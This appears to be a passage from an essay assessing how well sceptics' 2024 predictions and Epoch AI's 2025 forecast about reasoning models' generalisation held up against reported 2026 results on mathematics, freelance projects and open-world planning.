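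That mistake is more relevant to open-world planning than a badly drawn chart, because a good planner has to notice when its own earlier decision is at fault. GPT-6 Astra ran its experiment, got a surprising result and misjudged its cause. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

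### What the sceptics expected

Soon after o1 appeared, sceptics predicted that its gains would be limited to fields where answers are easy to check. *The Problem with Reasoners*, an essay from November 2024, claimed that such models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". It pointed out that o1-preview did worse than the cheaper GPT-4o at personal writing, and that DeepSeek's R1 reasoned about a haiku much as an ordinary model would. It also argued that chains of thought seemed to stop at around 10,000 tokens, and that the extra reinforcement learning needed to lengthen them might damage other abilities.

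The evidence so far goes against the strong version of this claim. Huan and colleagues found some transfer from training on mathematics alone, and reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities better than imitation did. Chains of thought have also become far longer. The essay also predicted that if companies built only better reasoners and not larger models, AI would remain at GPT-4's level in areas such as corporate strategy. This prediction is harder to judge because base models have improved as well, so nobody can tell from today's products whether better reasoning would have been enough.

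Epoch AI published a more careful forecast in early 2025. It expected models to become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", where pretraining supplies the relevant knowledge and answers are easy to check, significantly before AI could work reliably on a computer. It gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements more reliably than any top mathematician. It expected professional video editing, for example, to lag behind because good feedback on each edit is slow and expensive to get.

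The predicted order was right, since models were proving famous open conjectures by late 2026, when even the best one failed most of the freelance projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety judged that a one-minute animated advertisement by Claude Fable 5 was smoother than those by earlier models but still below professional standard. But the rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months suggests that the lag may be short for work that an agent can complete alone from a written brief. Other sceptics had expected RLVR to produce better coding assistants but no independent discoveries, and the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is strong evidence against their view.

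There is much less evidence about work that depends on other people and on slow, ambiguous results. The sceptics attributed the lag to a shortage of good feedback, and developers can try to create more of it with simulations, better judges and records of real projects. If that works, models could learn to plan in the open world by practising there, even if the sceptics are right that planning skill doesn't transfer well from mathematics.
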